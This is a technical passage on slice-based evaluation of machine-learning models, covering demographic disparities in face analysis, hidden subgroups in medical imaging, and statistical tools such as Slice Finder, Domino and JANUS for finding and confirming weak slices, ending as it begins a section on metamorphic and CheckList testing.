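| Face++ | 90.0% | 65.5% | 24.5 | 99.2% |
| IBM | 87.9% | 65.3% | 22.6 | 99.7% |

The paper labels these figures positive predictive value but uses them as accuracy. For Microsoft and IBM, the group figures average out to the overall figure, as accuracies should. About 270 of the people were darker-skinned women, so the Wilson interval for IBM's 65.3 percent accuracy on this group runs from about 59 to 71 percent, far below its overall accuracy.

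Slicing by one feature at a time would have understated the problem. Microsoft's program misclassified 10.7 percent of women and 12.9 percent of darker-skinned people, but 20.8 percent of darker-skinned women and 1.7 percent of lighter-skinned women. The overall score also depends on the make-up of the test set. With its accuracy on each group unchanged, Microsoft's program would score about 97.8 percent overall on IJB-A's mix of people, instead of 93.7 percent.

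A gap between groups doesn't show what causes it. The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, so photograph quality could have explained the result. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this on the 437 South Africans, whose portraits were consistent and whose skin types varied most. In that group, Microsoft's system misclassified 23.8 percent of the darker-skinned women and made no other errors. This makes image quality an unlikely explanation, although the comparison included only about 27 lighter-skinned women. The researchers also warned that skin colour itself may not be the cause, because it may go along with face shapes or styles of dress and grooming that were rare in the companies' training data.

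### What later audits found

According to a follow-up audit, *Actionable Auditing*, all three companies responded within seven months by releasing new versions, and their error rates on darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points.

The improvement didn't obviously spread to other tasks. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on photographs of 80 celebrities in October 2019. On gender, accuracy for the best and worst groups differed by 0.25 points for Microsoft and 0.5 for Amazon, both of which had been covered by earlier audits. The difference was 19.1 points for Clarifai, which no public audit had tested on gender. On guessing a person's age to within eight years, Microsoft and Amazon both had differences of about 29 points, and both did worst on darker-skinned women. Raji and colleagues suggest that companies may fix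 only the tasks that auditors test in public. Age is also a harder task, on which Amazon was right only 58 percent of the time overall, so there was more room for groups to differ. Each group consisted of 20 photographs each of 20 people, which is much weaker evidence than photographs of 400 different people.

Face recognition, which decides whether two photographs show the same person, has a similar history. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests algorithms that companies submit. In a large study of demographic differences, NIST (2019) found that rates of false positives, where an algorithm matches two different people, varied much more between groups than rates of false negatives, where it misses a true match. Many algorithms, but not all, had this problem. Among those that search a whole database for a face, the most equitable were also among the most accurate,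 so treating groups alike does not always require giving up accuracy. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* now lists each algorithm's best and worst false-match rates across two sexes, five age groups and five regions of birth, and the ratio between them. Singal (2026) reported in September, in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, that the disparities remain.

A British test shows how much a gap can depend on one setting. Police in the UK use face recognition to search a national database of custody photographs for unknown suspects. The program returns people whose similarity score exceeds a threshold. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports searches for 401 people among about 180,000 reference images. The testers reused photographs from a Metropolitan Police data set from a 2022 test of a different algorithm.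 In 3,914 of the searches, the person wasn't in the reference set, so any candidate above the threshold was a false positive.

A threshold of 0.8 produced false positives in 2.7 percent of those searches. The rate was 9.9 percent for Black women, 0.4 percent for Black men and 0.04 percent for white people. At 0.9 there were no false positives, but the program found only 91.9 percent of the people who were in the reference set, down from 99.0 percent at 0.8. It had found Asian and Black people at almost the same rate at 0.8, but at 0.9 it found 97.9 percent of Asian people and 86.9 percent of Black people.

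The test also shows why auditors should count people rather than pictures. The 9.9 percent figure comes from 60 women, who each appeared in about ten searches. Treating the searches as independent would give a standard error (the typical sampling error) of about 1.2 points. The National Physical Laboratory reports 2.6, presumably because it accounted for a face that causes one false match being likely to cause others.

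### Hidden subgroups in medical images

Sex and skin type are obvious features to slice by, but in medicine the feature that matters may be one that nobody thought to record. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines what happens when a single label such as "lung cancer" covers several kinds of case that look different and carry different risks.

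Their most worrying example is pneumothorax, air trapped around a lung, which can be fatal if untreated. They took an existing model trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax case in the test set by whether it had a drain, and the researchers measured the model's performance on each group.

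AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen X-ray with the condition than to a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on cases without one. It had apparently learned to recognise the drain, which is a treatment for pneumothorax. Since 80 percent of the pneumothorax cases had a drain, the overall figure mostly described patients whom doctors had already treated. The model did worse on untreated patients, who were the ones it could have helped.

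The researchers got a milder result when they listed subgroups in advance. A model for finding broken hips detected 98.1 percent of 643 fractures, but only 90.0 percent of the subtle ones and 91.1 percent of those in the neck of the thigh bone. Only 38 fractures were subtle, so the Wilson interval for them runs from about 76 to 96 percent. The model is very probably worse on subtle fractures, but how much worse is uncertain.

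Poor performance on a slice can also be a sign of bad labels. On a third collection, of X-rays labeled "normal" or "abnormal", the AUC was 0.91 overall and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. A radiologist reviewed the labels and found that only 60 percent of the joint-disease cases had originally been marked abnormal, so some of the model's apparent errors may have been correct answers.

### How Slice Finder searches for weak slices

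A data set with 15 recorded features has thousands of possible slices once a developer combines features, and few people can guess in advance which slices matter. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) describes Slice Finder, a tool that searches the combinations automatically.

It defines a slice as one or more feature values joined by "and", such as "country = Germany and sex = male". Numeric features such as age are first grouped into ranges. The search then looks for slices that are large and simple to describe, and on which the model performs clearly worse than on the rest of the data. A long list of conditions is hard to interpret, and a tiny slice has little effect on the model's overall quality.

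The main example is a model that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Chung and colleagues score it by log loss. For a single person, the log loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true answer. It is 0.11 if the model gave the true answer 90 percent probability and 2.3 if it gave 10 percent, so lower is better. A model that always answers 50 percent gets 0.69.

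| Slice | People | Log loss | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 30,000 | 0.35 | |
| Men | 20,000 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Women | 10,000 | 0.22 | −0.29 |
| Professional specialty | 4,000 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Bachelor's degree | 5,000 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Master's degree | 1,600 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| Doctorate | 400 | 0.56 | 0.33 |

The model does worse on men than on women, and worse the more advanced a person's degree. To decide whether such a difference is real, Slice Finder compares the slice (group 1) with the rest of the data (group 2) using Welch's t-test:

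$$t = \frac{m_1 - m_2}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1^2}{n_1} + \dfrac{s_2^2}{n_2}}}$$

Here *m* is the average loss in a group, *s*² is the variance of the individual losses and *n* is the number of people. The denominator is how much the difference would typically vary from one sample to another. The test suits slices because it doesn't require the two groups to have equal sizes or variances.

A large *t* shows that a difference probably exists, but the difference may still be trivial. Slice Finder therefore also computes an effect size:

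$$\phi = \frac{m_1 - m_2}{\sqrt{(s_1^2 + s_2^2)/2}}$$

φ is the difference in average loss, measured in standard deviations. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The number of people doesn't appear in the formula, so collecting more data makes the estimate of φ steadier but doesn't tend to increase it.

The census figures show why the tool needs both an effect size and a significance test. People with doctorates have a loss about 0.21 above everyone else's, with a standard deviation of about 0.65 inferred from the table. With 400 such people, *t* is about 6.5, which would almost never happen by chance. With 20 people and the same losses, the effect size would still be 0.33, but *t* would be about 1.5 and the difference could easily be due to chance. With 30,000 people, a difference of only 0.02 between men and women would be statistically significant, even though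 its effect size of 0.03 is too small to matter.

The search goes level by level:

1. The user chooses how many slices to find and a minimum effect size.
2. The program forms every slice with a single condition and sets aside those whose effect size is too small.
3. It sorts the remaining slices from largest to smallest and tests each for statistical significance. It reports those that pass.
4. It adds one more condition to each slice that failed either check, skips any result that lies inside a slice it has already reported, and repeats the process.
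5. It stops when it has found enough slices or has none left to try.

Computer scientists call this a breadth-first search of a lattice. The search is breadth-first because it checks all slices with one condition before it moves on to slices with two. The slices form a lattice because a slice with two conditions sits below both of the simpler slices that contain it.

Real data doesn't come with a list of weak slices, so Chung and colleagues created some by randomly flipping half the labels in chosen slices. The lattice search recovered them more accurately than a decision tree, which can't find slices that overlap, and much more accurately than a method that grouped similar people. On the unaltered census data, the top five slices were married people, husbands, wives and two groups each with a specific capital gain. Husbands and wives together make up nearly all the married people, so the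 list contains perhaps three separate findings.

Skipping everything inside a reported slice keeps the list short but can hide the worst group. In Microsoft's results from the face audit, counting an error as 1 and a right answer as 0, the effect size is about 0.33 for women, 0.50 for darker-skinned people and 0.60 for darker-skinned women. With a minimum of 0.4, which Chung and colleagues used in some of their experiments, Slice Finder would report "darker skin" and never examine darker-skinned women separately. With a minimum of 0.55, it would report neither women nor darker-skinned people as a whole, and would go on to find darker-skinned women. The tool has a slider for this setting, and it helps to try several values.

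### False alarms from many comparisons

A significance test at the 5 percent level flags a difference when chance alone would produce one that large less than 5 percent of the time. It therefore raises a false alarm on about 1 in 20 slices that have no real weakness. With eight independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34 percent. With 100 tests it is over 99 percent.

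Small slices make this worse for anyone who just looks for the lowest score. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 92 percent on every slice, and a developer checks 50 separate slices of 20 cases each. There is about a 60 percent chance that at least one slice will score 75 percent or lower.

The Bonferroni correction deals with the problem by dividing the significance level by the number of tests, so that each of eight tests has to pass at about 0.6 percent. It becomes very strict when there are thousands of tests, and the developer has to know the number in advance. Slice Finder uses alpha-investing instead. The program starts with a budget of allowed error, such as 0.05, and spends some of it on each test. A test that finds a significant slice earns some budget back, while one that finds nothing leaves less for later. The method keeps the expected number of false discoveries to at most a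 set fraction of the expected number of all discoveries:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}(\text{false discoveries})}{\mathbb{E}(\text{all discoveries})} \le \alpha$$

At α = 0.05, a developer should expect about one in 20 reported slices to be spurious. Slice Finder risks its whole budget on each test, which assumes that the large slices it tests first are the most likely to be real. If that assumption is wrong, an early failure can leave little or no budget for testing later slices.

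Correcting for multiple tests makes each test stricter, so more real differences are missed. The National Physical Laboratory mentioned this trade-off and decided that it didn't need a correction. The probability of a difference in false positives as large as the one between Black women and Black men arising by chance was below 0.001, so that difference would still be significant after a Bonferroni correction for 50 tests. For the difference between white and Black people in how often the program found a true match, the probability was 0.033, which wouldn't be significant after a correction for even two tests.

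A slice that a search picks for its bad score usually looks worse than it is, whatever correction is used, because the score is partly due to bad luck. Measuring the slice again on fresh data gives a fairer estimate of the gap.

### Slices as a release check

Slices can catch the problem Jordan warned about, where a new version of a model does better overall but worse on an important group. Suppose the old version is right on 92 percent of 10,000 cases and the new one on 93 percent, but accuracy on a slice of 200 of those cases drops from 80 to 70 percent. The new version gets 20 fewer cases right in the slice and 120 more right elsewhere.

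The team should compare the two versions case by case, because both answered the same 200 questions. The drop can be real even though the separate Wilson intervals for the slice, 74 to 85 percent and 63 to 76 percent, overlap slightly. Suppose the new version fixed 6 old errors and made 26 new ones. If it were no worse than the old one, each of those 32 changes would be equally likely to be a fix or a new error, and 26 or more would be new errors only about 3 times in 10,000.

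*AutoSlicer* (Liu, Rosen and Suganthan, 2022) describes a tool for doing this on large data sets. One example is a system that trains a new model every day and has to check that it is no worse than the previous day's. For each slice, the tool computes the difference between the new model's score and the old one's, then repeats the calculation on randomly resampled data to see how much the difference varies. The user sets a minimum slice size and a maximum number of conditions. Unlike Slice Finder, AutoSlicer also handles measures that aren't simple averages over cases, such as AUC.

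Liu and colleagues test each slice separately and report the significant ones, which leaves users largely to deal with false alarms themselves. In one experiment comparing slices with the whole data set, an exhaustive search tested 30,000 candidates at the 1 percent level and reported 317, too many for each one to block a release. If none of the 30,000 really differed, chance alone could flag up to about 300. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because many slices overlapped and the tool dropped those that lay inside others it had reported.

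A team can probably build a workable check from a short list of slices chosen in advance, each with enough cases and a stated limit on how far its accuracy may fall. The automatic search can then suggest additions. Even 20 slices tested at the 5 percent level will raise one false alarm per release on average, so a team that releases daily needs a stricter level or a second test set to confirm a drop.

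People can also overrule the result. Wilding and Boffey (*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*) reported that police forces successfully lobbied to use a system with known biases, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's test, trained staff check every match before police act on it. The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm that police can use at settings with no significant difference between groups.

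### Features that nobody recorded

All of these methods work only if someone has recorded the feature that defines the slice. Slice Finder could not have reported "no chest drain" as a slice of the chest X-ray data until a radiologist added that column. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) makes the same point about medical imaging in general: the failures that matter to patients don't always correspond to the information developers have. Hospitals also don't record some causes of failure, such as the properties of the image signal examined in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026).

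Recording more information can also do harm. Raji and colleagues point out that an auditor who wants to test a system on a small or vulnerable group has to gather sensitive data about its members. To build a diverse face-recognition data set, IBM used Flickr photographs of people who hadn't agreed to be included. If a label is missing because of cost or privacy, a developer can still look for groups of similar cases on which the model fails, but then has to work out what those cases have in common.

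## Finding weak slices that nobody has labelled

Photographs, recordings and free text rarely come with labels for the features that define a slice. A photograph may be labelled "car" with no record that the car is vintage or that the photo was taken from inside it. Slice discovery is the automatic search for groups of similar cases on which a model does poorly, without labels for what those cases have in common.

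In *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues demonstrate the idea on a standard image classifier that they used to tell cars from other objects. It made 155 errors on 50,000 photographs, and scrolling through them reveals no obvious pattern. Their tool, Domino, picked out groups such as car interiors, vintage trucks, racing cars and police vehicles. It also returned a group of images that seem to have nothing in common. Some of the 155 counted as errors only because the data set had labelled several cars as something else.

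### How Domino groups and names errors

Most slice discovery tools convert the examples into vectors, cluster them, rank the clusters and leave somebody to describe each one. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, do it this way:

1. Domino runs every image through CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and text from the web. CLIP converts an image into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and gives similar images similar numbers. It converts text in the same way, so a photograph of a snowy road ends up near the phrase "a snowy road".
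2. Domino sorts the images into clusters. The members of a cluster have similar embeddings and also tend to share a true label and a prediction from the model under test.
3. It ranks the clusters by how far the predictions differ from the true labels and keeps the top few.
4. It compares each cluster with thousands of candidate phrases and returns the closest one.

The second step fits a mixture model, which treats each image as a random draw from one of several clusters. Domino chooses the clusters that make this total as large as possible:

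$$\sum_{i}\log\sum_{j} P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,P(y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

Here *z*ᵢ is the embedding of image *i*, *y*ᵢ its true label, *ŷ*ᵢ the model's prediction and *S*ⱼ a cluster. The user sets γ, which controls how much the errors affect the clustering. At γ = 0 they have no effect, and the clusters group images that look alike. At a very high γ, the clusters mostly separate missed cars, false alarms and correct answers, whatever the images look like. A useful value lies between these extremes.

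The average embedding of a cluster of car photographs lies close to the word "car", which doesn't distinguish the cluster from other car photographs. Before naming a cluster, Domino therefore subtracts the average embedding of the cluster's most common class. The remainder represents how these cars differ from cars in general. For one cluster, the closest phrases described photographs taken from inside a car.

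### How PlaneSpot differs

Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, built a simpler tool called PlaneSpot. It takes its vectors from the last hidden layer of the model under test instead of from CLIP. It then compresses them to two dimensions, because clustering is generally easier in fewer dimensions, and adds the model's confidence in the right answer as a third. PlaneSpot ranks clusters by their error rate multiplied by their number of errors. A cluster with 20 errors in 50 images scores 8 and ranks above one with 6 errors in 6 images, which scores 6. A person has to look at the images and write the description.

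The better source of vectors depends on the weakness. A model that never learned to tell vintage cars from modern ones may give both similar vectors, which would make them hard for PlaneSpot to separate. A model that relies on a misleading clue, such as a chest drain in an X-ray, probably represents that clue in its own vectors. The tests by Eyuboglu and colleagues fit this explanation. On ordinary photographs, CLIP's vectors worked much better overall than the model's own, but the advantage was much smaller when the weakness came from a misleading clue. Domino also needs only a model's predictions, so it can test a model that a company offers only as an online service, whereas PlaneSpot needs access to the model's internals.

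### Tests with planted weaknesses

Researchers test these tools on weaknesses they planted themselves, as Chung and colleagues did with Slice Finder. Eyuboglu and colleagues trained a model to detect neckties in celebrity photographs, which they had selected so that people in neckties usually wore glasses too. The model correctly classified 99.1 percent of people without neckties, but only 51.9 percent of people without neckties who wore glasses. Domino, which had no labels for glasses, returned a cluster whose ten most typical images all showed people with glasses and no necktie.

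Eyuboglu and colleagues report that Domino found the planted slice in only 36 percent of 1,235 such tests on photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, while earlier methods found it in at most 23 percent. Domino gave the slice exactly the right name in 35 percent of cases. They warn that such a tool could give developers a false sense of security, since it misses most of the weaknesses it is meant to find.

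Plumb and colleagues planted weaknesses in image models by mislabelling training images, then tested whether tools could find them. In tests on simple computer-drawn pictures, PlaneSpot recovered 88 percent of the weaknesses and Domino recovered 64 percent. On real photographs the figures fell to 48 and 38 percent, even with a looser definition of success. The tools also did worse when a model had several weaknesses, often because they merged two into one cluster. It is an open question whether naturally occurring weaknesses are as easy to find as planted ones.

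### What people conclude from a slice

Before a developer can act on a cluster of images, somebody has to decide what the images share, and the model has to do badly on other images of that kind. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people draw correct conclusions from the output of Domino and PlaneSpot.

The researchers trained an image model on everyday photographs without planting any weaknesses and chose five objects it had to detect: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Each of the two tools supplied 20 slices. For comparison, the researchers made 20 more groups by drawing misclassified images at random. Fifteen computer science students each saw 20 images from each of 12 groups, without knowing where the groups came from. For each group, they described the kind of photograph they thought the model did poorly on and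 marked the images that matched. Three students described each group, which produced 180 hypotheses.

To check a hypothesis such as "people feeding a giraffe", the researchers used CLIP to search for matching photographs, inspected the results and kept up to 40. They counted the hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on these photographs was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on a comparison sample of the same object. They excluded 44 hypotheses because they couldn't find 15 matching photographs for each. Of the remaining 136, 70 were correct.

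The choice of comparison sample matters because CLIP tends to return clear, typical views. The model detected 58 percent of all the broccoli, but 88 percent in the 100 photographs that CLIP rated closest to "a photo of broccoli". The researchers therefore used CLIP to find both samples in the main check. They repeated it with all photographs of the object as the comparison, and then with a search that favoured images that matched the full description more closely than they matched the object's name alone.

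| Source of the images shown | Correct, main check | Correct, compared with all photographs | Correct, different search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% |

Both tools beat random errors under every check, but in the main check only Domino's advantage was statistically significant. The ranking is more reliable than the percentages, which depend heavily on how the researchers searched for images. Verdicts on individual hypotheses are also uncertain. If the model is right on 9 of 15 matching photographs, the Wilson interval for its accuracy runs from 36 to 80 percent. The matching photographs came from the same test set as the slices, so some of the errors that led to a hypothesis may also have counted as evidence for it.

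Slices that looked more coherent were no more likely to lead to a correct hypothesis. Students matched about 13 of the 20 images in a tool's slice to their description, compared with about 9 of 20 random errors. But among the tools' slices, the number of matching images barely correlated with whether the hypothesis was correct (0.06). When at least 15 images matched, 60 percent of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61 percent for all of the tools' slices.

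Plumb and colleagues had described how this can happen. Suppose a model is right on 90 percent of photographs of zebras with people. A tool that searches for errors may return only the other 10 percent. Since every image in that slice shows a zebra with a person and the model got every one wrong, a developer might conclude that the model always fails on such photographs. But the slice is a biased sample because it leaves out the photographs the model got right.

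People also described the same slice differently. All three students gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the tools' slices, and all three disagreed for 30 percent. They agreed on "broccoli on pizza", for example, but other slices could be explained in several ways. Radiologists looking at X-rays might agree more than students looking at everyday objects. Still, a developer who reads a slice alone has little reason to assume a colleague would see the same pattern.

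### Starting from a description

One response is to start with the description instead of the cluster. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for models that locate objects in an image. A language model generates hypotheses such as "bicycle at night", some from general knowledge and some from captions of the test images. A second model, which can read both images and text, then scores how well each object fits each hypothesis. The score is the probability the model assigns to "yes" when "yes" and "no" are the only options.

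If a hypothesis describes a real weakness, errors should become more common as the score rises. GH-ESD sorts the objects that score above 0.5, slides a window along the list and measures how steeply errors rise with the score in each window. It keeps the hypothesis if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2. The hypothesis "very distant cars" failed this test because its errors showed no consistent trend. The test is lenient, since a hypothesis could pass because of one short stretch of chance errors. Zhang and colleagues also tried a stricter correlation test with a significance threshold, which performed about as well.

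They tested GH-ESD on 12,000 images for which people had spent 1,500 hours matching errors to descriptions written by experts. On average, 73 percent of the ten objects that GH-ESD ranked highest for each known slice belonged to that slice, compared with 63 percent for *HiBug2* (2025), which tags each object and searches for combinations of tags with many errors. Tags work poorly for relationships such as "a dumpster that looks like a truck". GH-ESD also produced 102 slices, 74 percent of which matched a known weakness, while HiBug2 produced 3,666, of which 36 percent did.

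The test was easier than real use in one respect, because Zhang and colleagues replaced every error outside the known slices with the right answer, which removed the scattered mistakes that can mislead a search. The language model that wrote GH-ESD's hypotheses also judged whether they matched the experts' descriptions, which may have favoured its own wording. A repair experiment gives more practical evidence. Retraining a detector on photographs of bicycles raised its average precision for bicycles from 27.2 to 28.6, and giving extra weight to bicycles partly hidden by a person raised it to 33.6.

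*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) avoids the guesswork in describing slices by using a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts whether named concepts such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry" are present, and then predicts the diagnosis from those concepts alone. CB-SLICE finds the concepts whose values most affect the wrong predictions and clusters the misclassified images by the model's scores for those concepts. It describes each cluster by the concepts that contribute most to grouping its images together.

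They compared it with other tools on four data sets with known weak groups. The table gives the results for Domino and CB-SLICE on one version of the concept model. "Top 10" is the share of a slice's ten most typical images that belong to the weak group, and "whole slice" is the share of all its images that do.

| Task | Domino, top 10 | Domino, whole slice | CB-SLICE, top 10 | CB-SLICE, whole slice |
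|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land birds or water birds | 62% | 24% | 83% | 76% |
| Sex of a celebrity | 64% | 53% | 84% | 66% |
| Cats or dogs | 86% | 40% | 91% | 86% |
| Sum of two handwritten digits | 41% | 2% | 100% | 95% |

The concepts can also suggest why the model fails on a slice. In one slice of the digit task, the model read a 3 on the right as a 2 and answered 5 instead of 6, so it needed more varied examples of handwritten 3s. In another, it read both digits correctly as 1 but added them wrongly, because pairs of 1s without a misleading red colour were rare in training. Adding more of those pairs to the training data would address this.

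CB-SLICE requires somebody to label the concepts, and a team with a different kind of model also has to train a concept bottleneck model. CB-SLICE clusters only the errors, so a slice doesn't show how often the model succeeds on similar images. For example, the model correctly classified about 80 percent of land birds photographed over water, even though they were a known weak group.

### Decoys for language models

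Slice discovery developed mainly around image classifiers, and some versions for text are limited. *CASPER* (2026) notes that EDisa, for example, handles only classification, not text generation. *FailureScope* (2026) groups tasks by which of 18 language models fail on them. It sorted 1,253 hard tasks into 25 clusters, and the record of failures was more useful for grouping than the wording of the tasks. The clusters overlapped heavily, but they fitted the real record better than they fitted copies with each model's results shuffled among the tasks. This suggests that the failures have some structure, though it doesn't establish that a description of any one cluster would predict new failures.

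Shuffling can also test the individual descriptions. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, use it to estimate how often a search would report noise. Their procedure, JANUS, begins with a list of yes-or-no properties, such as "the question is long", fixed before anyone looks at the errors that will test them. It then works as follows:

1. The auditor splits the examples into a discovery set and a holdout set.
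2. For each property, the program computes the lift on the discovery set, which is the error rate of examples with the property minus the error rate of those without it.
3. The program makes decoys by taking a property's yes and no labels and shuffling them among the examples. A decoy has no real connection with the errors, so any lift it shows is due to chance.
4. The program uses the decoys to set a minimum size of lift and selects the real properties that reach it.
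5. It reports a selected property only if the holdout set shows a lift in the same direction of at least 10 percentage points.

For a possible threshold τ, the program estimates the share of selected properties that are false:

$$\frac{(L/K)\,D(\tau)}{\max(1, R(\tau))}$$

*L* is the number of real properties, *K* is the number of decoys, and *R*(τ) and *D*(τ) are how many of each reach the threshold τ. If 6 of 10 real properties and 8 of 200 decoys reach it, we would expect about 10/200 × 8 = 0.4 real properties to reach it by chance, so the estimated false share is 0.4/6, or about 7 percent. JANUS uses the lowest threshold that keeps this share at or below 10 percent.

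Repantis and colleagues applied JANUS to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from 2025. In the first audit, the model had to find a renewal code in a set of linked tables, and it answered 102 of 160 questions correctly. It was wrong on 65 percent of questions that needed three lookups to get from a project to its code and on 7.5 percent of those that needed one. Several times it stopped partway and returned a vendor's code instead. Five of the six properties JANUS confirmed involved the long chain of lookups and probably reflect a single weakness. The sixth was a lower error rate when the relevant rows were near the ends of the tables.

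JANUS confirmed nothing on samples from two public benchmarks, MuSiQue and LongBench v2. SliceLine, a conventional slice search, still found groups with high error rates in those samples, including one from LongBench v2 where the model was wrong 93 percent of the time. In a separate analysis of LongBench v2, questions dense with names had an error rate 36 points lower than the others on the discovery set, but only 5 points lower on the holdout set.

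The decoys had no advantage over a standard statistical method, the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which is a common alternative to the corrections that Slice Finder and similar tools use. This method ranks the properties by *p*-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a lift at least as large as the one observed. With *L* properties and a limit of *q*, it selects the first *r* properties, where *r* is the largest number for which the *r*th smallest *p*-value is at most *qr/L*. At *q* = 0.10, it selected the same six properties in the first audit and none on the benchmarks.

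Repantis and colleagues then shuffled the models' errors 50,000 times, so that any pattern a method reported had to be false, and counted how often each method still reported one.

| Audit | Properties | Decoys, discovery only | Decoys, after holdout | Benjamini–Hochberg, discovery only | Benjamini–Hochberg, after holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked tables | 10 | 11.0% | 3.3% | 5.4% | 1.4% |
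| MuSiQue | 7 | 9.9% | 2.6% | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| LongBench v2 | 41 | 23.0% | 8.5% | 4.6% | 1.4% |

The holdout set reduced false reports for both methods by more than half. Using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 on LongBench v2 cut the decoy method's final rate from about 8 to 4 percent, which was still higher than the standard correction's rate. Decoys are easy to explain, but a team with a fixed list of properties has little reason to prefer them to Benjamini–Hochberg.

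JANUS found nothing on the benchmarks, but that is weak evidence that the model had no particular weakness. In simulations of the same size, JANUS confirmed a real difference of 15 points less than 10 percent of the time. The difference had to be about 36 points in the two smaller searches, and 46 in the largest, for JANUS to confirm it four times out of five.

### Checking a discovered slice

A discovered slice is a hypothesis until somebody checks it on fresh data. The developer first writes a description precise enough for another person to apply, then collects new examples that fit it, including ones the model gets right. Whoever decides which examples fit shouldn't see the model's answers, because they could influence borderline decisions. The developer can then compare the model's accuracy on these examples in the same way as for any known slice. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024)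 describes SemSlicer, a tool for collecting the examples that tries to find all those matching a description, not only the failures.

Repantis and colleagues give a rough formula for how many randomly chosen fresh examples the check needs:

$$n \approx \frac{z^2}{(\delta-c)^2}\left[\frac{(p_0+\delta)(1-p_0-\delta)}{\pi}+\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{1-\pi}\right]$$

Here δ is the true difference in error rates, *c* is the smallest difference worth reporting, *p*₀ is the error rate outside the slice and π is the slice's share of the data. For an 80 percent chance that a real weakness passes the check, *z* is 0.84. Suppose the slice makes up 5 percent of the data, the error rate elsewhere is 10 percent and *c* is 10 points. The check then needs about 300 examples if the true difference is 20 points and about 1,100 if it is 15. A targeted search needs fewer labels, but it can favour easy images, as CLIP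 did with broccoli.

If the check fails, the description may be too broad. A model that does well on zebras with people might still fail when the person stands in front of the zebra, but that is a new hypothesis and must be tested on new examples. When the check confirms several slices, they may share one weakness. In an experiment in *HiBug2*, retraining a model on one slice also improved its accuracy on slices that overlapped with it. The developer should therefore measure the remaining confirmed slices again after each repair, before starting the next repair.

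## Behavioural tests that state what the model should do

A behavioural test states what a model should do with an input and checks whether the model does it. Error analysis and slice searches start from a set of examples with known answers, so they can find only the weaknesses that show up in those examples. With behavioural tests, a developer who suspects that a model mishandles negation can check this even if the data has few negated sentences, by writing some or by changing unlabelled sentences in a way that should have a predictable effect.

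### Comparing outputs with each other

The second approach uses metamorphic relations, which are rules about how outputs for related inputs should compare. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed it for ordinary programs, partly because testers often can't check an answer directly. One of the paper's examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. On a large network, a tester can't easily tell whether a route of length 34 is the shortest. But if every link works in both directions, the shortest route from A to C must be as long as the shortest route from C to A. The tester runs the program both ways, and if the lengths differ, the program has a fault.

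The identity sin(*x*) = sin(π − *x*) gives a numerical example. Suppose a program computes sines from only the first three terms of a standard series, *x* − *x*³/6 + *x*⁵/120. For *x* = 1 it returns 0.8417, which looks plausible to anyone who doesn't know the answer. For π − 1, about 2.1416, it returns 0.8800. The two results should be equal, and the gap is much too large to be a rounding error, so at least one is wrong. The comparison doesn't show which, and it can't catch an error that affects both results equally. For example, a program that returned twice the sine of every number would pass.

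Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write a relation as

$$\mathcal{R}_i(x_1,\dots,x_n) \Rightarrow \mathcal{R}_o(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n))$$

Here *f* is the program or model, 𝓡ᵢ is a condition on the inputs and 𝓡ₒ is a condition on the outputs. A test fails when the inputs meet 𝓡ᵢ but the outputs don't meet 𝓡ₒ.

*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sentiment analysis, which means labelling text as positive, negative or neutral. A model should give "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent" the same label. If it doesn't, something is wrong, even if no person has labelled either sentence. A company can therefore take thousands of unlabelled customer messages, make a small change to each and check all the pairs automatically.

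### The CheckList grid

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, built these relations into CheckList, a general method for testing language software. The tester fills in a grid. Each row is a capability that the task requires, such as vocabulary, negation, handling names, understanding the order of events, or coping with typing errors. The columns are three types of test:

- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known answers, much like a unit test. A sentiment model should label "This was a good flight" positive.
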